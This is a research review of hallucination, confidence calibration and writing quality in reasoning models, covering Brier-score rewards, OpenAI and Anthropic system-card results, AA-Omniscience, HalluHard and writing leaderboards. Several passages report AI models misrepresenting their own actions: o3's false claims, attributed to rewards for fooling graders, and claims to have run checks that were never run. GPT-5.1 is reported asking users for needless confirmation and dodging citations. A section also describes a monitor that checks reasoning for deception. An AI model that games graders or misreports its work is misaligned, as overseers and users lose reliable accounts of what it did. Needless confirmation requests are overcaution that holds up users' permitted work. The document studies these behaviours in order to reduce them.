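A model can also express doubt without declining to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer followed by a number $q$, the probability that the answer is right. The reward was:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The term $(q-c)^2$ is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is small when a model is confident in a correct answer or doubtful of a wrong one.

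To see why this reward favours honesty, suppose that an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right. The reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, so the average is:

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Whatever $p$ is, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$. That maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% confidence and only 0.20 when it states 100%. Under ordinary RLVR, the expected reward would be 0.6 in both cases.

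The reward needs both terms because, with the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that adding a correctness reward removes this loophole. This doesn't work with every measure of calibration. A logarithmic penalty, for instance, has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

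They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, training it either on math or on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model often had incomplete information. The table compares the two kinds of training with the base model. Calibration error here is based on the model's stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, trained subject (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | Calibration error |
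|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Math: none (base model) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Math: ordinary RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Math: with Brier score | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

Ordinary RLVR improved calibration on the subject used in training, largely because the model became more accurate, so its high confidence was more often justified. It made calibration worse on other subjects. Rewarding calibration with the Brier score greatly improved it on both the trained subject and other subjects, and lowered accuracy on the trained subject by less than one point. But on other subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still more than 20 percentage points.

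Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of imitation training before reinforcement learning on math. This reduced the calibration error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect the imitation training caused forgetting.

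The method doesn't always work easily. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to use a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning and say only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setup. This may be because the algorithm has little to compare when the model gives nearly the same number every time. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that even models trained successfully with the Brier score tend to state a few round numbers, so their confidence is only a coarse guide.

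### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI tried a related repair on a much larger model, in response to o3's false claims about its own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to make such claims, because tricking an unreliable grader earns a high reward.

To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were programming tasks that needed network access or hardware the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's web browser or made it return errors. A third group lacked something essential, such as the image a user was asking about.

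The table compares the new model with o3. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in programming tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Deception with broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Deception about missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Deception fell by 64% to 90% on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, the model still failed to abstain on 47% of unanswerable questions, down from 56%. Some of that benchmark's question types, such as matters of opinion, are not among the training tasks OpenAI lists. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to admit certain kinds of failure more than to say "I don't know" in general.

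The new recall score is also lower than the 0.66 that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for o1, although differences in test setup could explain some of the gap.

OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' written reasoning for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a validation test, about a fifth of the responses it flagged were not deceptive. The two models also differed in other ways, so the honesty training may not explain the whole improvement.

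A later model lost part of this improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some test prompts made strict demands, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed them instead of pointing out that there was no image. Its rate of deception in real use was 1.6%, still slightly lower than GPT-5's. Following instructions and admitting that an image is missing are both rewarded abilities, and they can conflict even though neither involves math.

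### The cost in math and code

The small experiments disagree about how much a repair reduces accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the Brier-score reward on Qwen3-8B and found a larger loss than Damani and colleagues had. With that reward, average accuracy across five math benchmarks was 4.3% lower than with Ma and Wen's own method, which matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR.

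They explain the loss as a conflict between raising accuracy and reducing overconfidence. The responses a model is most confident about tend to be right more often, so making correct responses more likely tends to raise the model's average confidence. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof because the proof describes the best possible final result, not the path training takes to reach it.

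Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its answer and trained the two parts separately. The reward for correctness affected only the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration affected only the stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary RLVR. The earlier loss thus came from how the rewards were combined.

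*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also separates the ability to answer from the decision to answer. It trains models to abstain when they can't meet a confidence target stated in the prompt. With abstention switched off, the models answered about as accurately as models trained with ordinary RLVR. A model can therefore score lower after abstention training because it attempts fewer questions, without having become worse at solving them.

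In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after each of its later training stages. After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, one stage taught the model to answer either with or without long thinking, and another then used reinforcement learning on a wide range of general tasks, with rewards from fixed rules, reference answers and human preferences. The table shows scores with thinking switched on.

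| Test | After reasoning training | After adding a non-thinking mode | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ToolUse (using tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

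The two later stages lowered the math score by 2.4 points and the programming score by 2.7, while the other scores in the table rose by 7 to 22 points. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and they chose to accept the loss. Most of the fall in math came before the general reinforcement learning, which lowered the score by only another half point.

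The comparison shows that the other scores could still rise substantially after reasoning training. Because it begins after that training, it can't show whether the training had lowered them. So far, the size of any remaining gap has depended heavily on the method, which counts against the damage claim. But none of these studies varied the amount of RLVR while keeping the repair method the same, so they don't rule out a gap that grows with much longer training.

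### Finding the fault first

All these repairs began with a fault that researchers had noticed and could test for. Shi and colleagues needed problems they knew were unanswerable, and Li and Ng needed passages that could confirm or contradict the reasoning. Scoring a model's confidence with the Brier score requires knowing whether each answer is correct. OpenAI built its impossible tasks around situations in which earlier models had been especially deceptive.

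New faults can appear after a repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) expands the company's deception checks to cover two behaviours its researchers had found in GPT-5.1: asking users for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A reward for admitting that an image is missing would not have addressed either behaviour.

The same system card describes a weakness closer to the original problem. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations that scores responses against written criteria, GPT-5.4 asked for much less background information than GPT-5.2. This made its answers more precise when the user had given enough detail, but it was worse at asking for information that might be missing. OpenAI could detect the change because the criteria cover when a model should ask for more context.

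## Have hallucination rates fallen in later reasoning models, and why?

Later reasoning models make far fewer factual errors than o3 did, at least in long answers about well-documented subjects. On short questions about obscure facts, progress came later, and much of it came from models declining to answer. Newer models haven't always hallucinated less than their predecessors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave more wrong answers than an earlier Claude model on three of four tests, although it had more factual knowledge.

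### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after o3, and said it had trained the model partly to reduce factual errors. In one test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web, as ChatGPT does by default. Another language model, also with web access, checked the responses for errors. The share of factual claims that contained an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main, GPT-5's non-reasoning model, the same two shares were 26% and 44% lower than for GPT-4o.

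People who checked the claims independently agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. Even if OpenAI was too generous to its grader, random grading mistakes probably didn't create the improvement, because they would add false alarms to both models' totals and make the gap look smaller. To create the improvement, the mistakes would have had to favour gpt-5-thinking's style of writing.

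OpenAI also used two public benchmarks that ask for long answers. LongFact has one set of prompts about broad concepts and another about specific objects, such as people and places, while FActScore asks for biographies. This time o3 graded the responses by listing their factual claims, searching the web and marking each claim true, false or unsure. The error rates in the table are percentages of claims, read from OpenAI's charts by matching bars to models in legend order. This matching is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets, with and without browsing.

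| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | Off | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| gpt-5-main (not a reasoning model) | Off | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| o4-mini | Off | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| o3 | Off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| o3 | On | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

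Most of the fivefold fall was a recovery from unusually high error rates in o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o, which came out before any of OpenAI's reasoning models, was already at about 1% on LongFact. Per claim, o3 made four to seven times as many errors as GPT-4o, a much clearer loss than on PersonQA, where the two hallucinated about equally often.

On LongFact, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking was almost level with gpt-5-main, an ordinary model of the same generation, and on biographies it made about half as many errors. The two may differ in size and in other ways that OpenAI didn't disclose. Still, o3 had been much less accurate than an ordinary model in long answers, and by August 2025 that gap had disappeared.

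GPT-5 improved much less on SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single answer. OpenAI ran this test without web access. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions answered wrongly, and the last column shows the remainder.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
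| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 |

The main reasoning model gave six fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than o3, and abstaining more often accounted for five of those six. The smaller model improved much more, entirely by abstaining more often. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, had a lower hallucination rate than gpt-5-thinking, although it answered only a fifth as many questions correctly.

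Results on the long and short tests probably differ partly because a model writing a biography chooses what to include. If it is unsure what year someone married, it can leave out the marriage, and nobody will notice. A SimpleQA question would require the year, so the model has to guess or say that it doesn't know. GPT-5's main reasoning model still nearly always guessed.

### Later OpenAI and Claude models

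OpenAI later moved to a harder test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Mowshowitz's system card review *GPT 5.5* says OpenAI had already used such conversations for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: whether the new response contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the fall in the hallucination rate, from 12.2% to 4.2%, but doesn't say which test they come from.

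OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Selecting conversations with reported errors can also make a new model look better than it is. If the older model in the comparison produced some of those errors, the test includes its known failures, which the new model may avoid just by making different mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in one of its own tests, where Claude Opus 4.6 scores badly because Anthropic built the test from prompts that had made that model hallucinate.

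Astra also reported its own work more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol did. On programming tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims to have run a check that the model hadn't run, Sol misled users four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often.

Anthropic's results are easier to interpret because the company reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covers two versions of one model. They share the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without web access on four sets of questions:

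- 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people;
- SimpleQA Verified, Google's variant of SimpleQA;
- AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics from economically important fields;
- ECLeKTic, a Google test in twelve languages.

On all four, Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, had a much higher net score (right answers minus wrong ones) than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. But it gave wrong answers more often on three of the four, and in that sense it hallucinated more. Opus 4.8 had raised its net score mainly by abstaining when it was unsure, while Mythos 5 raised its score by getting more questions right.

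Opus 4.8 also did better at rejecting false premises. Anthropic asked about each premise directly ("Does X exist?") and then with a question that assumed it was true ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the premise both times. Mythos 5 came second, ahead of Mythos Preview and the two previous Opus models.

The next Claude models did not abstain more. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. This is the same kind of change as from o1 to o3, but much smaller.

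### How two error rates can disagree

AA-Omniscience, one of Anthropic's four tests, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it with 6,000 difficult questions and an unusual definition of the hallucination rate. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly and $w$ the share it answers wrongly. The rate $h$ is then:

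$$h = \frac{w}{1-a}$$

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. The measure is therefore the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly. It doesn't show how often users will see a wrong answer, which is $w$, or $h(1-a)$. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention.

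When the test came out in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate, but their hallucination rates were over three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which was below 30%. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, which had no reasoning training, had one of the lowest rates at 51%. GPT-5 had improved greatly in long answers, but evidently not in admitting when it didn't know obscure facts, as SimpleQA had already suggested.

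OpenAI's models had this weakness for most of another year. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with Astra's accuracy 4 percentage points higher. Suppose Sol got 50 of every 100 questions right. It would have got 46 wrong and left 4 unanswered or partly answered, while Astra would have got 54 right and about 23 wrong, and left about 23 unanswered or partly answered. Wrong answers roughly halve in this example, but only 4 of the 23 avoided errors become right answers, and the rest become abstentions or partial answers. The balance would be similar at other plausible levels of accuracy.

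In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and called the new set *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models score lower on it, so its results aren't comparable with the earlier ones for Sol and Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on this version, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. The other row of the table comes from the same kind of calculation, using Carbon's hallucination rate and its net score of 54.

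| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |

(Carbon's shares add up to slightly more than 100 because the figures are rounded.) Fable 5.1 answered most questions correctly and guessed at most of the rest, so its hallucination rate was 69% even though it gave about three right answers for every wrong one. Compared with Carbon, it gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one in the net score, so those extra attempts lowered Fable 5.1's score overall.

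Argon's 4% hallucination rate doesn't make it the most reliable source of facts, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Argon isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score is at most 46. With a 4% rate, that means it answered no more than about half the questions correctly.

Learning more can even raise the rate. On the original version of the test, CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 vs Claude Opus 4.8* gives Opus 4.8 an accuracy of 46.6% and a hallucination rate of 35.9%, so it got about 19% of all the questions wrong. Fable 5's accuracy was 61.0%. If it had also got 19% wrong, its hallucination rate would have been 49%, because fewer questions were left for it to decline. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. The way the rate is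 calculated may explain part of that gap, though Anthropic's own results show that Fable 5's underlying model did give more wrong answers on most of its tests. Fable 5's safeguards also redirected 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, which answered them instead.

Developers could train on part of this test, because Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. When version 1.1 launched, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so there is no sign that training on the public questions has inflated the results.

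### A test with citations

Error rates near 1% on LongFact leave little room to measure further progress. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to stay difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, except on programming questions.

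A judge model then finds and reads the sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist, if the citation is wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper to claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but it says answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any.

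The table shows average hallucination rates across the four subjects, as percentages.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 64.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 | not tested |

These rates are much higher than GPT-5's 1% on LongFact, but the standard is much stricter. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and many of the questions concern details that appear only in the full text of a specialised document. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 by 11 to 13 points, which is the useful result for comparing models over time. The test comes from outside OpenAI, although OpenAI's smaller model GPT-5-mini wrote many of the questions and judged the answers. A bias towards OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain a difference between two of them, so this is fairly good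 evidence that factual accuracy kept improving after GPT-5.

Fan and colleagues checked their judge against two postgraduate students on about 120 claims from ten responses. The judge's verdicts matched the students' joint verdicts on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The check covered only the research questions, but the judge seems accurate enough for differences of ten percentage points to be meaningful.

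Thinking before answering lowered hallucination rates in OpenAI's models but made no real difference overall in DeepSeek's. With thinking on, DeepSeek's model did slightly better on three of the subjects but worse on programming, where its hallucination rate rose from 67.8% to 74.6%. These comparisons switch thinking on and off, so they measure the effect of thinking, not of reasoning training.

More thinking didn't reliably reduce hallucinations further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

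Errors also tended to build up over a conversation in the subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, probably because the model draws on its earlier answers when writing new ones.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but little known, to see when the models would abstain. Models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess because they have usually seen some trace of a real item, which gives them a small chance of being right. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking on, especially about little-known items, while DeepSeek's model tended to abstain less. AbstentionBench had found that reasoning fine-tuning lowers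 abstention, so as of early 2026 the effect of reasoning varied between developers' models.

### What caused the fall

Web browsing is part of the reason users now see low error rates. It cut o3's errors on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% of claims, and Opus 4.5's error rate on HalluHard from 60.0% to 30.2%. On SimpleQA, Fan and colleagues reported 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5-thinking with web search, while OpenAI measured 55% without it. But browsing can't explain the drop in errors from o3 to GPT-5, because GPT-5-thinking without a browser made fewer errors than o3 with one on all three sets of long answers.

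Browsing also reduces faulty references more than it reduces misreporting of what sources say. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that their sources didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues blame this partly on papers that exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open. On legal questions, search didn't lower the rate, which was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

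Greater knowledge explains very little of the change from o3 to GPT-5, since accuracy on SimpleQA rose by only one percentage point. It matters more in the recent Claude models, whose net scores rose because they gave more right answers. Larger models also hallucinated less on HalluHard. Without thinking, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for the smallest GPT-5 model, 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the full one. But a lack of knowledge can't explain why a model as knowledgeable as o3 wrote so many false sentences about well-documented subjects.

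OpenAI explained o3's results on PersonQA by saying that the model made more claims overall. If that was the cause, GPT-5 might have improved by making fewer claims. A shorter answer will have a lower error rate per claim if the model drops its most doubtful claims, but not simply because it is shorter. Suppose a biography makes 15 claims about well-known details, all correct, and 5 about obscure ones, 4 of them wrong. The error rate is 20%. Leaving out the obscure details would reduce it to zero, but the model would know no more than before, and the reader would lose one correct detail.

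Readers often want such caution, but a more cautious model doesn't necessarily know more. The simple factuality reward tested at Meta and the University of Washington produced this kind of caution. We can't tell from a hallucination rate per claim whether GPT-5 also became more cautious.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.2's lower rates with thinking have another cause. In HalluHard's legal questions, the judge checked up to five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500. GPT-5.2 supplied 1,267 claims without thinking and 1,477 at the highest setting, and the number of different references it cited rose from 647 to 920. Its hallucination rate fell by 20.7 points over the same range, so thinking made its answers both more detailed and more accurate.

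On short questions, hallucination rates fell in OpenAI's models and in Opus 4.8 mostly because the models declined to answer more often. This still helps users, who can look for the answer elsewhere instead of being given a falsehood they may not recognise. But the rate can rise again as soon as a developer trains the next model to attempt more questions, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

The companies point to their training. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when answering without browsing, and that it "especially focused" on complex, open-ended questions of fact. Anthropic says it trains Claude to answer accurately when it is confident, to decline when it isn't, and not to invent facts or sources. Neither company has published a comparison of models trained with and without these measures, so the evidence that the training worked is circumstantial.

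The results support OpenAI's account. GPT-5 improved greatly on long answers to open-ended questions, which OpenAI says it concentrated on, but only slightly on closed-book SimpleQA. A general increase in knowledge should have helped with both. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on reported errors was largest at the lowest reasoning settings, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on long thinking. That is more consistent with a change in what the model learned during training than with better checking of its answers as it writes them.

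### When facts became part of the training

Developers noticed the factual errors, trained against them and then reported fewer, with the biggest improvement in the area where OpenAI says it tried hardest. This is what one would expect if a reward for correct math and code had neglected facts and developers then began to score them, so the fall in hallucination doesn't refute the argument that such a reward neglects other abilities. It would have refuted the argument if factual errors had fallen in models whose training still checked only math and code.

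The results are much harder to reconcile with the damage claim, that training on checkable problems harms factual accuracy even when developers also reward accuracy. According to The Next Web, the score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.6% for its Astra model, while the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. OpenAI does not publish how much RLVR went into each model, so a model with the same factual training and less math training might still be slightly more accurate. But gpt-5-thinking matched or beat gpt-5-main on nearly every factual test, which makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely.

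Factual accuracy was also the easiest of the lost abilities to bring into training. Reference works already existed, but developers lacked an inexpensive way to check long answers against them. A language model with a search engine can now do this, though far less accurately than a program can check arithmetic. OpenAI's grader agreed with people on three claims in four, and HalluHard's judge was wrong, according to the students, about one time in eight when deciding whether a source supported a claim. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward it used to make GPT-5 more factual. If the reward came from a grader like these, factual accuracy improved even though the grader was often wrong and much less reliable than the checks usually used in RLVR on mathematics.

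Abstention rates will probably keep rising and falling, since no single scoring rule suits every use. Under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, as in the net score, makes answering worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be reasonable for a quiz but is far too low for a drug dose. Opus 4.8 declined more questions than earlier models, and Mythos 5.1 declined fewer than Mythos 5, although all of them had extensive training. Because the changes go in both directions, they look more like the result of different training choices than a lasting effect of learning to reason.

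## Have abilities that no program can check improved as well?

Experts generally rate the professional work and writing of the latest reasoning models above that of reasoning models from late 2025. It is much less clear whether the newer models write better than the models that came before reasoning training, because few people have compared the two in blind tests. The fall in factual errors doesn't show that they do, since developers could check facts against references but had no similar way to check taste.

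How much weight the results deserve depends on who judged them. Doctors and software maintainers have fairly clear standards, and professional writers have trained taste. Ordinary readers often disagree about stories, and language models used as judges may share the faults of the writing they grade.

### Professional work

HealthBench Professional is an OpenAI test with 525 cases based on the ways clinicians use AI. Physicians wrote the marking criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists communication, safety and awareness of context among the qualities they cover, so the criteria turn part of a doctor's judgement into points that a language model can mark. OpenAI gives these results for its recent models:

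| Model | Length-adjusted score | Unadjusted score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The unadjusted score rose by 11 points while the answers got shorter, so longer answers can't explain the improvement.

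Earlier progress was slow. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, which lists published results, gives scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI introduced the test when GPT-5.4 was its current model, so most of the gain came after the company could measure this kind of work. That fits the neglect claim, but it could also mean that later models learned to satisfy these particular criteria. OpenAI says that gains on the test have reliably predicted gains on other evaluations it had held back, which makes the second explanation less likely.

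The choice of cases may exaggerate the gains, as in OpenAI's test of user-reported errors. According to Wizwand, the designers included extra cases that recent OpenAI models had handled badly. But Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from other companies, scored only 47.0 and 43.8. If the selection had made OpenAI's models look much worse than they were, these two should have scored well above them.

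Physicians who answered the same requests scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. This doesn't show that Astra has better clinical judgement than a doctor, because marking against a list favours answers that cover every point, and a specialist may leave out what a colleague already knows. The grader, GPT-5.4, may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

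Scores on OpenAI's older and more general HealthBench have barely risen, from 56.5 for GPT-5.5 to 58.3 for Astra. OpenAI believes this test is close to a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences between models' scores reflect little of the quality of their answers.

GDPval, another OpenAI test, covers real tasks from 44 occupations. In the latest version run by Artificial Analysis, models work with a computer terminal and a web browser, and receive ratings based on blind comparisons of their finished work. These ratings only compare models with one another, so they can't show whether a client would accept the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "targeted training" for professional work, so a high rating may not be a by-product of training on math and code.

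FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, has a stricter standard. It consists of 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and a model succeeds only if a maintainer would merge its change. Code that passes its tests can still fail, because a maintainer also has to be able to read it and look after it for years. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in its comparison. Even in programming, where reasoning training has been especially intensive, the top-scoring model failed about half the tasks. Cognition released this version only in October 2026, so it doesn't yet show a trend across model generations.

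### What professional writers prefer

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* is a leaderboard for creative, business and everyday writing. The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, who compare two responses without knowing which models wrote them. Surge AI based its first results on more than 5,000 of these comparisons.

One prompt was for a quiet story about a man who dislikes cats and helps an elderly neighbour look for one she may not own. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's version, in which the man keeps walking with her after he stops expecting to find the cat. Gemini 3 Flash's version seemed cold to the judge and relied on stock details, such as a timid ginger cat and a lonely old lady.

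The table shows ratings for successive models from two companies. The ranges appear to be margins of error.

| Model | Rating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 955 | 930–980 |
| GPT-5.4 | 980 | 964–997 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1038 | 1020–1055 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1015 | 995–1035 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1038 | 1019–1056 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1055 | 1032–1079 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |

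If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 106 points means that judges would prefer it to GPT-5.2 about 65% of the time, which is a clear improvement. Claude's progress was less steady, since Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored about 1,040.

This is the best available evidence that writing has improved during a period of heavy reasoning training. It doesn't show whether reasoning training had damaged writing earlier, because the leaderboard leaves out GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last major models without such training. The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Kimi K2 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, scored 885, while the later K2.5 scored 993 and K3, at its maximum reasoning setting, scored 1,066. Moonshot changed much else between these models, but their writing evidently didn't get worse overall.

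### OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2

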